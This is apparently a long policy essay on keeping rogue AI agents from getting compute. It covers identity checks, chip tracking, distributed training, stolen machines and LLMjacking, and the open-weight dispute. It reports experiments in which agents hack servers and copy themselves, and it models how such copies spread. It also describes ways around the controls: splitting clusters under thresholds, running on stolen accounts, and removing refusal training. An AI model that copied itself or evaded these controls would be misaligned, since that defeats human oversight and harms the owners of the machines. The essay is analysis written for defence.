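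All three numbers are uncertain. Criminals don't report their income, so researchers extrapolate it from seizures, surveys and studies of particular markets. The figure for compliance costs includes some work that banks would do anyway to protect themselves from fraud. Europol estimated in 2016 that authorities in the European Union confiscated about 1.1% of criminal proceeds. That is eleven times Pol's share, though Europol's figure includes money found through ordinary police work. An error of that size wouldn't change Pol's conclusion about interception, because compliance would still cost about nine times as much as the $33 billion that authorities would then have recovered.

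A more serious objection is that interception is the wrong measure, because identity checks can also deter some people from crime, help detectives prove a case, and force criminals to pay for laundering. If the rules raised launderers' fees by 5% of the money they handled, offenders would lose up to $150 billion a year on Pol's estimate of criminal income, fifty times what the authorities intercept. Much of that money would go to other criminals, so it would not all be a gain to society, but crime would be less profitable. In the inequality, *s* could be almost 1 while *d* was 0.95. Nobody has measured these effects well enough to show that they justify the expense.

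A failed identity check should be easier to correct for rented compute than for money. A launderer only has to fool the bank once, because the bank can't retrieve money that has been moved and spent on a house. An AI agent on a rented machine needs that machine for as long as it runs, so a provider that discovers the deception in week three can still switch it off. This helps less if the agent has copies elsewhere, since losing one machine then does it little harm.

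Banks may refuse a whole category of customers who look risky when the large fine for serving the wrong client outweighs the small fee from a legitimate one. They have closed the accounts of charities that work in war zones and of firms that send migrants' wages home. Compute providers could likewise turn away new companies without a trading history, and researchers in countries that their compliance departments don't know well.

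### Finding the chips themselves

Identity checks depend on somebody noticing who the customer is. Chip tracking starts with the hardware. A manufacturer can put a secret key into each chip, and a trusted server can then test the chip's location:

1. The server sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its key, which shows that this particular chip is answering.
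3. The server stops the clock when it receives the reply.

No signal travels faster than light, so if a chip's reply to a server arrives after *t* seconds, the chip is at most *c·t*/2 away, where *c* is 300,000 kilometres a second. A reply after two milliseconds means the chip is within 300 kilometres. An owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem closer. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip smuggled there would take at least 17 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore, too long to pass for a chip in a local data centre.

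The method is practical if chips can keep their keys secret and owners let them connect to the internet. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in May 2025, would require advanced chips to have some form of location verification before export. The case for the bill rests on smuggling, since an export licence evidently doesn't ensure that a chip stays in its approved location. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips had been smuggled into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000.

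Tracking a chip's location does not reveal who is using it. The customers targeted by the November rule rent chips that are where their owners reported them, and a rogue agent renting chips in an American data centre would do the same. Tracking would help more against an agent, or a group working with one, that tried to build a large cluster from smuggled hardware. It would not work on the many older chips that lack the feature, or on the graphics cards in ordinary gaming computers.

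A register of chips would record who owns each chip as well as where it is. If owners had to report every sale of a large number of chips, as sellers of cars do, officials could find unexplained gaps in the records and would know whom to contact in an emergency. Registration covers only those who comply, but this is less of a weakness for advanced chips than it was for guns, because only a few companies make the chips and nearly all go to businesses. A data centre with thousands of them also uses as much electricity as a small town, so it would be hard to run one for long without the power company knowing.

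### Training across many small sites

Large clusters are easy to find, so an offender might try to train a model without one. In ordinary training, the chips process separate batches of examples and combine their results after every step, which requires very fast connections. *Distributed training* lets groups of chips work separately for longer before combining results. In DiLoCo, a method from Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023), each group trains its own copy of the model for several hundred steps. The groups then average their changes and continue from the result. Eight groups using this method performed as well as a fully synchronised system while communicating 500 times less.

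A model with 10 billion parameters takes up about 40 gigabytes, which takes about 320 seconds to send over a connection of one gigabit per second. If each training step takes ten seconds and the groups of chips exchange results after every step, they spend about 97% of their time waiting. Exchanging results every 500 steps reduces that to about 6%. In late 2024, the company Prime Intellect used a related method to train a model of this size on machines across three continents.

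Twenty sites with 500 H200s each would have 10,000 chips in total, yet every site would be below the November threshold. The rule partly addresses this because, as Morrison Foerster explain, it adds together "linked" data centres, meaning those that share resources and balance work as a unified whole. That definition fits one operator with several buildings better than it fits a customer renting from twenty unrelated companies, none of which knows about the others.

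Such a customer would still face obstacles. Every site has to hold a full copy of the model, which becomes difficult as models grow, and coordination gets harder with more sites. The published demonstrations are also much smaller than the training of a leading model. At an assumed $2 per chip per hour, 10,000 chips cost $480,000 a day. Twenty providers might each miss the pattern, but somebody has to move more than $14 million a month to pay them, and banks' own checks begin to matter at that scale. Distributed training therefore weakens controls on compute most for wealthy organisations. An ownerless agent gains less from it, unless it has found machines it doesn't have to pay for.

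### Who pays for the checks

Official estimates of the burden can be very small. The Bureau of Industry and Security expected the January 2026 export rule to add 100 licence applications a year and 28.3 hours of paperwork in total, or about 17 minutes per application. The estimate covers the forms but not what a buyer spends on screening its users and securing its buildings. Caixin Global's *US House Passes Bill to Curb China's Cloud Access to AI Chips* (2026) reports that the technology industry expects the Remote Access Security Act to raise compliance costs and cause privacy problems through stricter identity checks and monitoring.

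Much of the expense is fixed, which favours large companies. If a compliance programme costs $500,000 a year, a provider with a million customers spends 50 cents on each, while a provider with 1,000 customers spends $500. To reduce this disadvantage, the 2024 proposal took a provider's size and risks into account. It also offered exemptions to companies with approved security practices, but applicants had to submit a written account of their programme, which is easier for large firms because they have more lawyers.

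The November rule puts an extra burden on some newcomers abroad by requiring licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a higher risk of diversion. Morrison Foerster notes that the rule exempts qualifying buyers headquartered in the United States. A large American cloud company can therefore expand in São Paulo more easily than a Brazilian start-up can, even if the start-up has never had a suspicious customer.

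Small providers may decide it is safest to turn away anyone who is hard to verify. Most of those people will be students, researchers and young companies with ordinary work to do, and some will go to markets that don't check identity. Chicago's underground gun market worked badly partly because it had so few customers. A strict check on small rentals could spare anonymous GPU markets that problem by sending them honest customers, who bring money, attract more sellers and make a rogue agent's rentals less conspicuous.

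## Stolen machines: how far rogue agents could spread without renting anything

An identity check stops an agent only if the agent tries to buy or rent computing power. An agent that breaks into somebody else's machine avoids the check, and one that takes over a cloud account uses an identity the provider has already verified. The effectiveness of these checks therefore depends on how much computing power an agent could steal and how long it could keep it.

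There are several things to steal:

- An *API key* is a password that lets a program use a hosted model at the key owner's expense. A thief can send requests with it, but the provider still runs the model and can cancel the key.
- An exposed model server answers requests from anyone on the internet, usually because its owner set it up carelessly. A thief can use the model without controlling the machine.
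- A cloud account lets a thief start new machines in the customer's name and run any open model on them.
- A hacked server with suitable GPUs also lets a thief run any open model, with no cloud bill to give the theft away.

An agent can install a copy of itself only in a stolen cloud account or on a hacked server. With a stolen API key or an exposed model server, it uses somebody else's model, and it stops working when the owner notices unless it has another key or server to switch to.

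### An experiment in self-copying

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment at Palisade Research, a non-profit group that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. Each run used two machines. The first held a model's weights and a harness, and the second ran a website with a flaw the researchers had planted. The researchers told an agent to break into the second machine, copy the model and harness onto it, and start the model, and they gave the agent no further help. A run succeeded if the new copy answered a request.

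The researchers tested four open-weight Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and these copied their own weights. They also tested Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models. These couldn't copy themselves because the companies don't release their weights, so the researchers gave them the weights of the largest Qwen model to install.

| Agent | Weights it installed | Working copies, when the agent did not refuse | Runs in which it refused |
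|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen's | 6% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen's | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen's | 81% | 10% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen's | 0% | 6% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | Qwen's | 0% | 33% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen's | 33% | 56% |
| Qwen3.5, 122 billion parameters | Its own | 19% | 62% |
| Qwen3.5, 35 billion | Its own | 0% | 4% |
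| Qwen3.6, 35 billion | Its own | 13% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6, 27 billion | Its own | 33% | 19% |

In less than a year, the rate rose from 6% to 81% for Claude and from 0% to 33% for GPT. These figures are rough. GPT-5.4 succeeded in 12 of 36 runs, so its true rate could be anywhere between about 20% and 50%. But Claude's rise is too large to be explained by chance.

Little of Claude's latest improvement at copying itself was in hacking. Opus 4.5 took control of the second machine in all 37 runs it attempted. It started the software that runs the model in 26 of them, but only six copies ever answered a request. Opus 4.6 was much better at getting its copies to answer requests, which is ordinary system administration. AI companies train their models to do such work for paying customers, so a model's ability to copy itself will probably keep improving even if nobody trains it to hack.

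A Claude agent that spread this way would leave behind Qwen agents, which would make further copies much less reliably than Claude. The largest Qwen model succeeded in 19% of its own runs.

The 27-billion-parameter model is the most worrying entry in the table. It did as well as GPT-5.4 while running on a single A100, a data-centre GPU that Nvidia introduced in 2020 and that rents for $1 to $2 an hour. The researchers also tested it on real cloud machines in four countries, starting one copy in Canada with a single set of instructions. It broke into a machine in the United States and installed itself there. The new copy did the same to a machine in Finland, and the third copy did the same to one in India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes. The researchers then stopped it, although the last copy was working and could have continued.

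These machines were much easier to take over than most real ones. Each had a single simple flaw and none of the usual defences, such as software that detects intruders or limits repeated attempts. Each also stored its own login details where the agent could find them, which real websites rarely do. The researchers told the agents where to find the target, and every target had a GPU large enough for the model, which few servers on the open internet have. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle to this kind of spread is probably finding servers that have suitable GPUs and that current open models could break into, but they did not test this.

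The experiment also measured only the agents' ability to copy themselves, since they were following instructions. According to Air and colleagues, the UK government's AI Security Institute has seen no model try to copy itself unprompted in its tests, even though the models' measured ability to do so rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. An agent with no wish to survive might still copy itself to get more compute. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* points out that companies reward models for solving problems by any means they can find, and more compute helps with most problems.

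### METR's forecast of 2024

Researchers studied this danger before any model could carry out every step. Josh Clymer, Hjalmar Wijk and Beth Barnes considered in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024) what might prevent agents from multiplying on their own. The paper was published by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do without help. They found no decisive barrier to agents reaching a population equivalent to thousands or even millions of human workers.

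The agents in this forecast would pay for their compute partly through a fraud in which a criminal poses as a manager or supplier and persuades an employee to transfer money. If agents took 5% of the proceeds of this kind of fraud, they would make hundreds of millions of dollars a year. At an assumed $2 per GPU per hour, $200 million would rent about 11,400 GPUs for a year. The agents could spread these across many hidden clusters, which the authorities would struggle to find and shut down.

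An agent that pays for its machines has to deal with sellers and move large sums of money. Identity checks at cloud companies and banks could interfere with both, so they are more useful against the agents METR imagined than against the one in Palisade's experiment.

METR nevertheless gave this threat lower priority than others. The harm that ownerless agents would add is hard to estimate, partly because agents can spread freely only after somebody has published or stolen the weights of a capable model, and by then criminals and hostile governments can use the same model deliberately. AI companies also lowered the threat's priority. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic removed self-replication from the abilities that trigger its stricter security measures, and that OpenAI moved it from the risks that can delay a release to a list of research topics.

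In 2026, METR examined the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, a summary of the findings, reports that agents could plausibly start small unauthorised operations inside these companies, but could not keep them running against a determined effort to shut them down. A company searching its own machines for an agent has a large advantage over police searching machines around the world, because it knows what hardware it owns and can switch all of it off.

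### What thieves already steal

Criminals already steal access to AI models, a crime that security companies call *LLMjacking*. Google Cloud's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes fraudulent bills of hundreds of thousands of dollars and underground markets for the stolen credentials. Muncaster's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (2026) reports that some businesses have lost up to $1 million. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* reports that a bill can reach $100,000 within minutes.

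These sums are painful for a business, but they buy less compute than one might expect. At $2 per GPU per hour, $1 million pays for 10,000 GPUs for 50 hours, or 57 GPUs for a year. A bill that grows by $100,000 in minutes also attracts attention. To keep a stolen account, an agent would have to use far less compute, so it would need many accounts.

Exposed model servers are more numerous. Scans by the security companies SentinelOne and Censys, published in January 2026, found about 175,000 of them in 130 countries. This count is a poor guide to how many copies of an agent could run, because many of the servers are probably ordinary computers running small models, and being able to send questions to a server does not give a thief control of it. But attackers look for these servers systematically. Techzine's *first large scale llmjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* describes an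 organised campaign, Operation Bizarre Bazaar, in January 2026. *LLMjacking evolved* (Clark, 2026) reports that in June, researchers at the security company Sysdig found attackers using stolen AI compute to build hacking tools.

The closest case so far to an agent running on stolen AI became public in October 2026. That summer, the security company Symantec had captured a malicious agent's complete instructions with a *honeypot*, a decoy made to look like an unprotected AI service. Poireault (2026), in *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks*, reports that the agent was to find exposed AI models and use them to plan and carry out break-ins. It was to steal passwords and install software that earns cryptocurrency, working for up to 100,000 steps without asking a human for approval.

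Humans ran this operation, although the title of Fadilpašić (2026), *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet*, suggests a machine acting on its own. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) quotes the Symantec researchers at length, and they refer throughout to the tool's operators. The operators sent their instructions to the decoy believing it was a working model. They called the setting that let the agent proceed without permission "Skynet". The agent was meant to do what they wanted, so it was neither rogue nor ownerless.

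The decoy did not run any of the agent's tools, so the instructions are evidence of what the operators intended, not of how many machines they captured. But an ownerless agent could use the same design. Its harness could run on a cheap hacked computer with no GPU and use one exposed model after another for its reasoning. The agent would depend on careless owners leaving models exposed, and the quality of its reasoning would change each time it switched models.

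### A model of the spread

A simple equation, which biologists use for populations with limited room, helps to compare the ways of fighting such an agent. Let *n* be the number of copies running, each on one machine, and *K* the number of machines they could use. While nearly all of those machines are free, each copy makes *r* new copies a day. As the machines fill up, this rate falls in proportion to the share still free, 1 − *n*/*K*. Owners and police meanwhile remove copies at a rate of *k* a day. The number of copies changes at the rate

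d*n*/d*t* = *r·n*(1 − *n*/*K*) − *k·n*.

At first, *n*/*K* is close to zero and the population grows at a rate of about *r* − *k*. Growth stops when new copies only just replace the ones removed, so that *r*(1 − *n*/*K*) = *k*. Solving for *n* gives

*n* = *K*(1 − *k*/*r*).

If *k* is equal to *r* or larger, the copies die out. With invented values of 10,000 for *K* and 0.5 a day for *r*, the results are:

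| Removal rate *k*, per day | At first, the number of copies | Copies in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Doubles every 1.7 days | 8,000 |
| 0.3 | Doubles every 3.5 days | 4,000 |
| 0.45 | Doubles every 14 days | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | Slowly falls | None |
| 0.6 | Halves every 7 days | None |

Faster removal becomes more valuable as *k* approaches *r*. Raising *k* from 0.3 to 0.45 eliminates three-quarters of the copies and quadruples the doubling time. A further increase to 0.5 eliminates the rest.

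Suppose the agent could rent 6,000 of the 10,000 usable machines and steal the other 4,000. An identity check that closes off 90% of the rentals reduces *K* to 4,600, and at a removal rate of 0.3 the population settles at 1,840 instead of 4,000. Even a perfect check would leave 1,600, all on stolen machines. If owners also repair half of the machines that the agent could steal, the repairs and the imperfect check together reduce the population to 1,040. In this version of the model, neither measure can eliminate the agent, because neither affects whether *r* exceeds *k*. Better detection can, because it raises *k* on both rented and stolen machines.

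Repairing machines probably does more good than this calculation implies. As vulnerable machines become rarer, an agent that has to search for them will take longer to find each one, so *r* should fall along with *K*. Suppose that the agent relies entirely on theft, that 4,000 machines are vulnerable, and that *r* is proportional to that number, starting at 0.5. If owners repair 2,000 of them, *r* falls to 0.25, which is below the removal rate of 0.3, so the agent dies out even though 2,000 machines are still vulnerable. Vaccination can end an epidemic without reaching everybody for the same reason.

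The equation also assumes that an agent can retake a machine as soon as its owner has cleaned it. If owners also fix the flaw when they clean a machine, each removal reduces *K*, and the population may rise for a while and then collapse.

Nobody knows the real values. In Palisade's experiment a copy took 30 to 60 minutes, which would allow dozens a day if nothing else limited the agent. Air and colleagues compare this with ten days, the median time businesses took to detect an intruder according to Mandiant, a security company owned by Google. If owners remove copies at a constant rate and half of them survive for ten days, the removal rate *k* is (ln 2)/10, or about 0.07 a day. The number of copies would then grow if each copy made another every two weeks.

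That threshold is low, although the ten-day figure covers all kinds of intruders, many of whom use very little computing power. An agent that keeps an expensive GPU busy all day is more likely to disturb the person who paid for it. Still, copying takes so little time that an agent's survival would depend almost entirely on how quickly it could find the next machine. Air and colleagues left out this step, so we can't tell from their results whether *r* on the real internet would be above or below *k*.

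### Who has to do the work

Patching and detection also cost money, and law-abiding owners pay most of it. But a company that patches its servers keeps out thieves, blackmailers and spies as well as rogue agents, whereas a student who sends a passport scan to a cloud provider gains nothing from it. Part of the cost of patching therefore doesn't count as a burden in the inequality, because owners would want to pay it anyway.

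If a government orders everyone to secure their machines, careful owners will comply and spend time proving it, while the agent spreads to the machines of those who ignore the order. This resembles the argument about gun registration, except that the people who disobey here are negligent rather than malicious. A cloud company can reach many of these owners without a law. It can cap what a new account may spend, ask for confirmation when a customer who has never used a GPU requests fifty, and warn customers whose model servers are open to the internet. Honest customers would rarely notice these measures.

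Detecting a copy of an agent is harder than these examples suggest. Making one involves moving a large file (about 119 gigabytes for the biggest Qwen model in the experiment), and running it keeps a GPU busy, but AI companies do both every day. Air and colleagues also found that their agents transferred the files in several ways and set up each copy differently, which makes it hard to write a rule that catches them all. Some agents didn't transfer the weights from the first machine. They downloaded them from Hugging Face, as thousands of legitimate users do, because Qwen's makers publish them there.

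### Why stolen compute is a poor substitute, for now

In 2016, a program called Mirai infected several hundred thousand cameras, routers and other household devices and used them to overwhelm websites with traffic. None of those devices had enough memory to run a useful language model. The number of vulnerable machines with large GPUs limits how far a rogue agent could spread, and these machines are expensive enough that their owners usually care how they are used.

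Stolen machines are also unreliable. The owner may restart one, reinstall its software or notice that it has slowed down. An agent would also have to compete with other criminals for the same machines, and some of them install software that takes up the whole processor. Symantec's decoy received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses, mostly from people or programs looking for AI services to exploit or trying out stolen keys.

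Scattered machines are good enough for some purposes. A thousand copies of an agent can each send fraudulent emails from a different country, and losing one hardly affects the others, so *d* could be fairly high for this kind of work. For training a large new model, *d* is close to zero, because training needs thousands of closely connected chips that stay available. An agent that relies on theft could become a lasting and costly nuisance long before it could build a better version of itself.

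Better models would weaken several of these limits at once, starting with hardware. The 27-billion-parameter model takes up 54 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, which is too much for any gaming graphics card. Compressed to half a byte per parameter, it takes up about 14 gigabytes and fits on many of them, but loses some ability. Air and colleagues did not run it on such a card, but they expect consumer hardware to be sufficient. *K* would then include a great many home computers, although people turn those off at night.

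A more skilful agent could also break into servers that today's open models can't, find them sooner, and hide better once inside. That would raise *K* and *r* and lower *k*. It would not need to invent new attacks. Sabin (2026) argues in *Rogue AI agents expose internet's frail foundation* that agents could overwhelm the internet's defences just by carrying out familiar ones faster. Defenders can use the same skill to find and repair flaws, but they have to repair every machine, including those whose owners have forgotten about them, while the agent needs only the ones they miss.

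### Emergency measures that harm everyone

If copies multiply faster than owners can remove them, a government might consider drastic action. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise, run four times by RAND, in which participants advised the US president during a global cyberattack by rogue agents. Many participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread so widely. They also disagreed about what to do until they knew who was responsible, because the right response to a Chinese attack would not be right for an agent that nobody controlled.

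Some responses would do limited damage. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) proposes automatic cut-offs for accidents and progressively harsher measures for an agent that resists. AI companies are also building kill switches, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), but researchers don't yet know whether these would work on a system designed to evade them. A company's kill switch would also have no effect on open weights running on someone else's server.

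*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a RAND paper (Vermeer, 2025), examines three options the United States could use on its own, quickly and worldwide, if such measures had failed and an agent threatened humanity.

The first is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth. Each would produce an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that creates damaging voltages in wires and circuits. A single pulse is strong enough to do this over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take roughly 150 explosions. Data centres might survive, because a windowless building with metal siding weakens the pulse tenfold. The pulses might also knock out the electricity grid, which the people fighting the agent would need too. Other nuclear powers could mistake the explosions for the start of a war.

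The second is to shut down the internet, and Vermeer considers three ways of doing it:

- *Withdrawing routes.* The largest networks tell all the others where to send data. If they stopped doing so together, most of the internet would become unreachable, but most of these networks are probably outside the United States.
- *Switching off the address book.* Thirteen root servers underpin the system that turns website names into numerical addresses, and nine of their twelve operators are American. Most lookups would fail after about a day. An agent that had stored the numerical addresses could carry on without them.
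- *Cutting the connections.* There are more than 600 undersea cables, existing or planned, and over 1,000 sites where networks exchange traffic. Disabling the 10 or 20 busiest sites and certain groups of cables would disrupt most traffic, but satellites and private links would remain.

An internet shutdown would reduce *r* in the growth equation, because copies could no longer reach new machines. But it would not remove existing copies, and it might also reduce *k*, since security teams use the internet to send each other warnings and repairs. Vermeer notes that people would have to organise the clean-up without the internet. Hospitals, banks and power companies would also lose their connections.

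The third option is to release other AI programs against the agent. Some, which Vermeer calls "digital vermin", would copy themselves onto vulnerable machines and use up the computing power the agent needs, which would reduce *K*. Others, which he calls hunter/killer AI, would find and delete the agent's copies, which would raise *k*. These programs would have a large advantage because a government could give them whole data centres, while the agent had to rely on stolen machines. Vermeer thinks these tools are more likely to work than the other options, but they don't exist yet. They would also break into innocent people's machines, and their makers might lose control of them.

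Vermeer concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable, and that governments should concentrate on prevention and on planning with other countries in advance. To estimate roughly what prevention might be worth, suppose a shutdown stopped a tenth (an invented share) of the world economy, which produces about $300 billion of goods and services a day. Each day would cost $30 billion. Identity checks on every cloud customer, which cost $200 million in the earlier invented example, would pay for themselves if they reduced the chance of a one-day shutdown by 0.7 percentage points. They can't do that against an agent that would spread just as widely on stolen machines, but spending the same $200 million on repairing those machines and detecting intruders sooner might.

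## Openly released models: restrictions that cannot recall a copy

An agent that has found a machine to run on also needs a model. Some of the agents in Palisade's experiment downloaded one that its developer had published on Hugging Face. A government that wants to keep a model away from rogue agents has to act before publication, because nobody can retrieve the copies afterwards.

### What a developer gives up

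A developer who publishes a model's weights permanently loses the control that the provider of a hosted model keeps, according to both the *International AI Safety Report* and the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The developer can no longer run every user's requests through *classifiers*, programs that detect dangerous content.

When the US government restricted Anthropic's Fable in June 2026, the company switched it off for every customer (Khawam, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, 2026). If Anthropic had published Fable's weights, it could have closed its download page, but every existing copy would have kept working. Later improvements don't reach those copies either. Frank Teruel of the security company Arkose Labs said that AI companies can put classifiers in front of their own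 models, but that "the copies already downloaded never will" have them (Axios, *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot*, 2026).

A model's built-in refusals are part of its weights, so every copy includes them. But anyone who has the weights can change them, and AISI says that people can often undo refusal training easily. Only one person has to do so, because that person can then share the altered copy.

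Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, objects that further training can weaken the safeguards of hosted models as well as open ones. Some companies let customers train their own versions of a hosted model, and researchers have used this service to weaken safeguards. But those versions stay on the company's machines, where the company can inspect or delete them.

### Kimi K3 and the dispute of July 2026

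On 16 July 2026, the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. It scored near the top of industry benchmarks and cost far less to use than comparable American models, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*. Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights by the end of the month.

US officials accused Moonshot of using Fable's outputs without permission for *distillation*, which means training a model on another model's outputs. Moonshot denied this. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert also doubted the accusation because Fable had come out only five weeks before K3.

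On 20 July, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that the administration might ban the most advanced Chinese models. Officials had considered four milder measures the year before:

- adding Chinese AI companies to the Entity List, which would have cut off American access to their models without a licence;
- publishing an official warning about the companies;
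- letting American firms host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for any breach;
- using powers over domestic supply chains against the models.

Colleagues who feared that regulation would stifle innovation had stopped all four, and some of them had since left the government. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed AI companies of wanting the government "to eliminate their open-source competition".

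The industry responded on 24 July with an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). PPC Land counted 77 signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta. By 2 August there were 235, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). The signatories accepted that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. But they argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They also defended distillation as a common technique and wanted narrower legal remedies for its unlawful uses.

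Anthropic did not sign. On 27 July, the day Moonshot published K3's weights, Anthropic released a statement in which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had never advocated a ban on open weights. He called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He asked instead for tighter controls on the sale of advanced chips to China, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, before release.

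The White House then backed off, at least for now, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. In mid-October, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found that the government had neither put the companies on the Entity List nor banned commercial use of their models.

### Who would have paid for a ban

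The signatories and Amodei both thought that a ban on Chinese models would hurt people who had done nothing wrong. The signatories thought start-ups, universities and businesses would have to pay the price of a leading model even for simple tasks and would become dependent on a few suppliers. Amodei wrote that a ban on use by American businesses would do nothing about attacks, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". His argument combines the burden claim with the futility claim. He added that a ban would protect companies like his own from competition, but said this had never been his aim.

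In AISI's tests, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task on hacking exercises that both models always solved, while the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. A company that had to switch from DeepSeek to Opus for 10,000 such tasks a month would pay $125,000 instead of $2,800. That is a high estimate of the burden, since many businesses could switch to a cheaper American model, but a start-up might not survive even a tenth of the increase.

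Amodei's own proposals would impose different burdens. Testing would fall on the developers of the most capable models, and he spoke favourably of industry plans that would exempt weaker models made by start-ups and universities. Chip controls reduce chipmakers' sales. Action against distillation can affect ordinary customers, because a company has to look for suspicious patterns in everybody's requests. Zhou reports that in October Anthropic introduced a detection system with a false-positive rate below 0.1%. If that rate applies to accounts, the system could flag up to 1,000 of every million honest customers.

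Both sides had money at stake. Anthropic sells access to closed models, while Nvidia profits when more people buy chips to run open ones. The Just Security article argues that Anthropic's position on distillation would in practice let officials exclude its Chinese competitors based on unproven allegations. But whether Amodei is right about who the attackers are doesn't depend on his motives, and the letter's signatories had strong reasons to agree with him on that point.

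### Use, publication and testing

The word "ban" covered several proposals in July. A government can forbid its own firms to use certain models, forbid developers to publish weights, or require developers to test a model before publishing it. These rules bind different people, and they leave a rogue agent with different choices:

| Rule, if only the United States adopted it | Who would have to obey | What a rogue agent could still download |
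|---|---|---|
| Ban on use by domestic firms | American businesses | Every open model, old or new |
| Ban on publication | American developers | Existing models and new foreign ones |
| Testing before publication | American developers, and foreign ones that want to sell in the US | Existing models, new ones that pass, and foreign ones whose developers ignore the result |

**A ban on use** of Chinese models would hardly affect a rogue agent. American cloud companies might stop hosting the models, so an agent could no longer reach them there with stolen keys. It would also find fewer of them on servers that American businesses had carelessly left open to the internet. But it could still download the weights. Defenders would lose some useful tools, including GLM-5.2, which Hugging Face used to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's agents.

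In October, Congress was considering restrictions of this kind that would apply only to government. Zhou describes a House bill that would stop federal agencies from using Chinese models or buying software built on them, with exceptions for security research and some other uses. A proposed defence law would also cover models that other developers derived from certain Chinese ones. Such rules may be a sensible way to protect government computers from hidden flaws, but they are not meant to stop attackers elsewhere from using the models.

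**An American ban on publication** would reach further, but it would not have stopped the release of the strongest open models of 2026, which were Chinese. When AISI ran its tests, it rated GLM-5.2, released in June by the Chinese company Z.ai, as the best open model at hacking. K3 then overtook it, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Another article on Just Security argues that a ban would shift the worldwide spread of open AI towards Chinese models without slowing China's progress.

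China could change this. According to *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026), Beijing was reportedly considering export restrictions of its own, which might include open weights. If both countries stopped the publication of open weights, and developers elsewhere didn't fill the gap, rogue agents would have to rely on the models of 2026 while defenders' closed models kept improving. People could still improve the old models somewhat by training them further or giving them better harnesses, but the gap would probably widen each year. A joint ban could therefore do considerable good despite the copies already in circulation.

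**Testing** helps only if a bad result can prevent publication. On 23 July, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, released a joint evaluation of K3's hacking abilities. K3 was far behind the leading American models, but its safeguards did not stop it from developing exploits (programs that use a security flaw) or attempting offensive operations. Moonshot published the weights four days later despite this warning, and the evaluators had no power to prevent the release.

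Just Security's proposal would let a model onto the American market only if it passed a test. If a foreign developer's model failed and the developer published it anyway, the rule would work like a ban on use, stopping American firms but not a rogue agent. Amodei accepts that testing has to be global to be effective. China already makes developers submit models to a regulator before offering them to the public. The regulator checks for forbidden political and other content, but it could in principle add tests for dangerous abilities.

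The US government's framework is much weaker. It is voluntary, applies before release, and expressly exempts open models after release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* opposes bans but says there is no reason to exempt open models from requirements to reduce risk. Some developers delay release voluntarily. Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 while it completed safety work, as Abdullahi reports in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

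### Attacks with open tools

In August 2026, the Israeli security company Dream described a "near-autonomous" attack on a government. CyberScoop reports that suspected Chinese hackers had attacked Taiwan and taken personnel records. Their agents searched vulnerability databases and published research for techniques that would work on the target's systems, in what the attackers called "Learning Cycles". Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* says that the attackers compromised 85 accounts and took 2,564 records in about four days, and that Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed the attack.

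Dream recovered only the harness, the software around the model, which the hackers had built from two public programs, Hermes and OpenClaw. CyberScoop describes the theft as an attack with open-source AI models, but the newsletter Exploring ChatGPT points out that we do not know which model did the reasoning. It may have been an open model on the hackers' own machines or a hosted one that failed to refuse. The theft is therefore weak evidence about open weights, though it shows how much people can do with a free harness, which no rule on weights would have kept from them.

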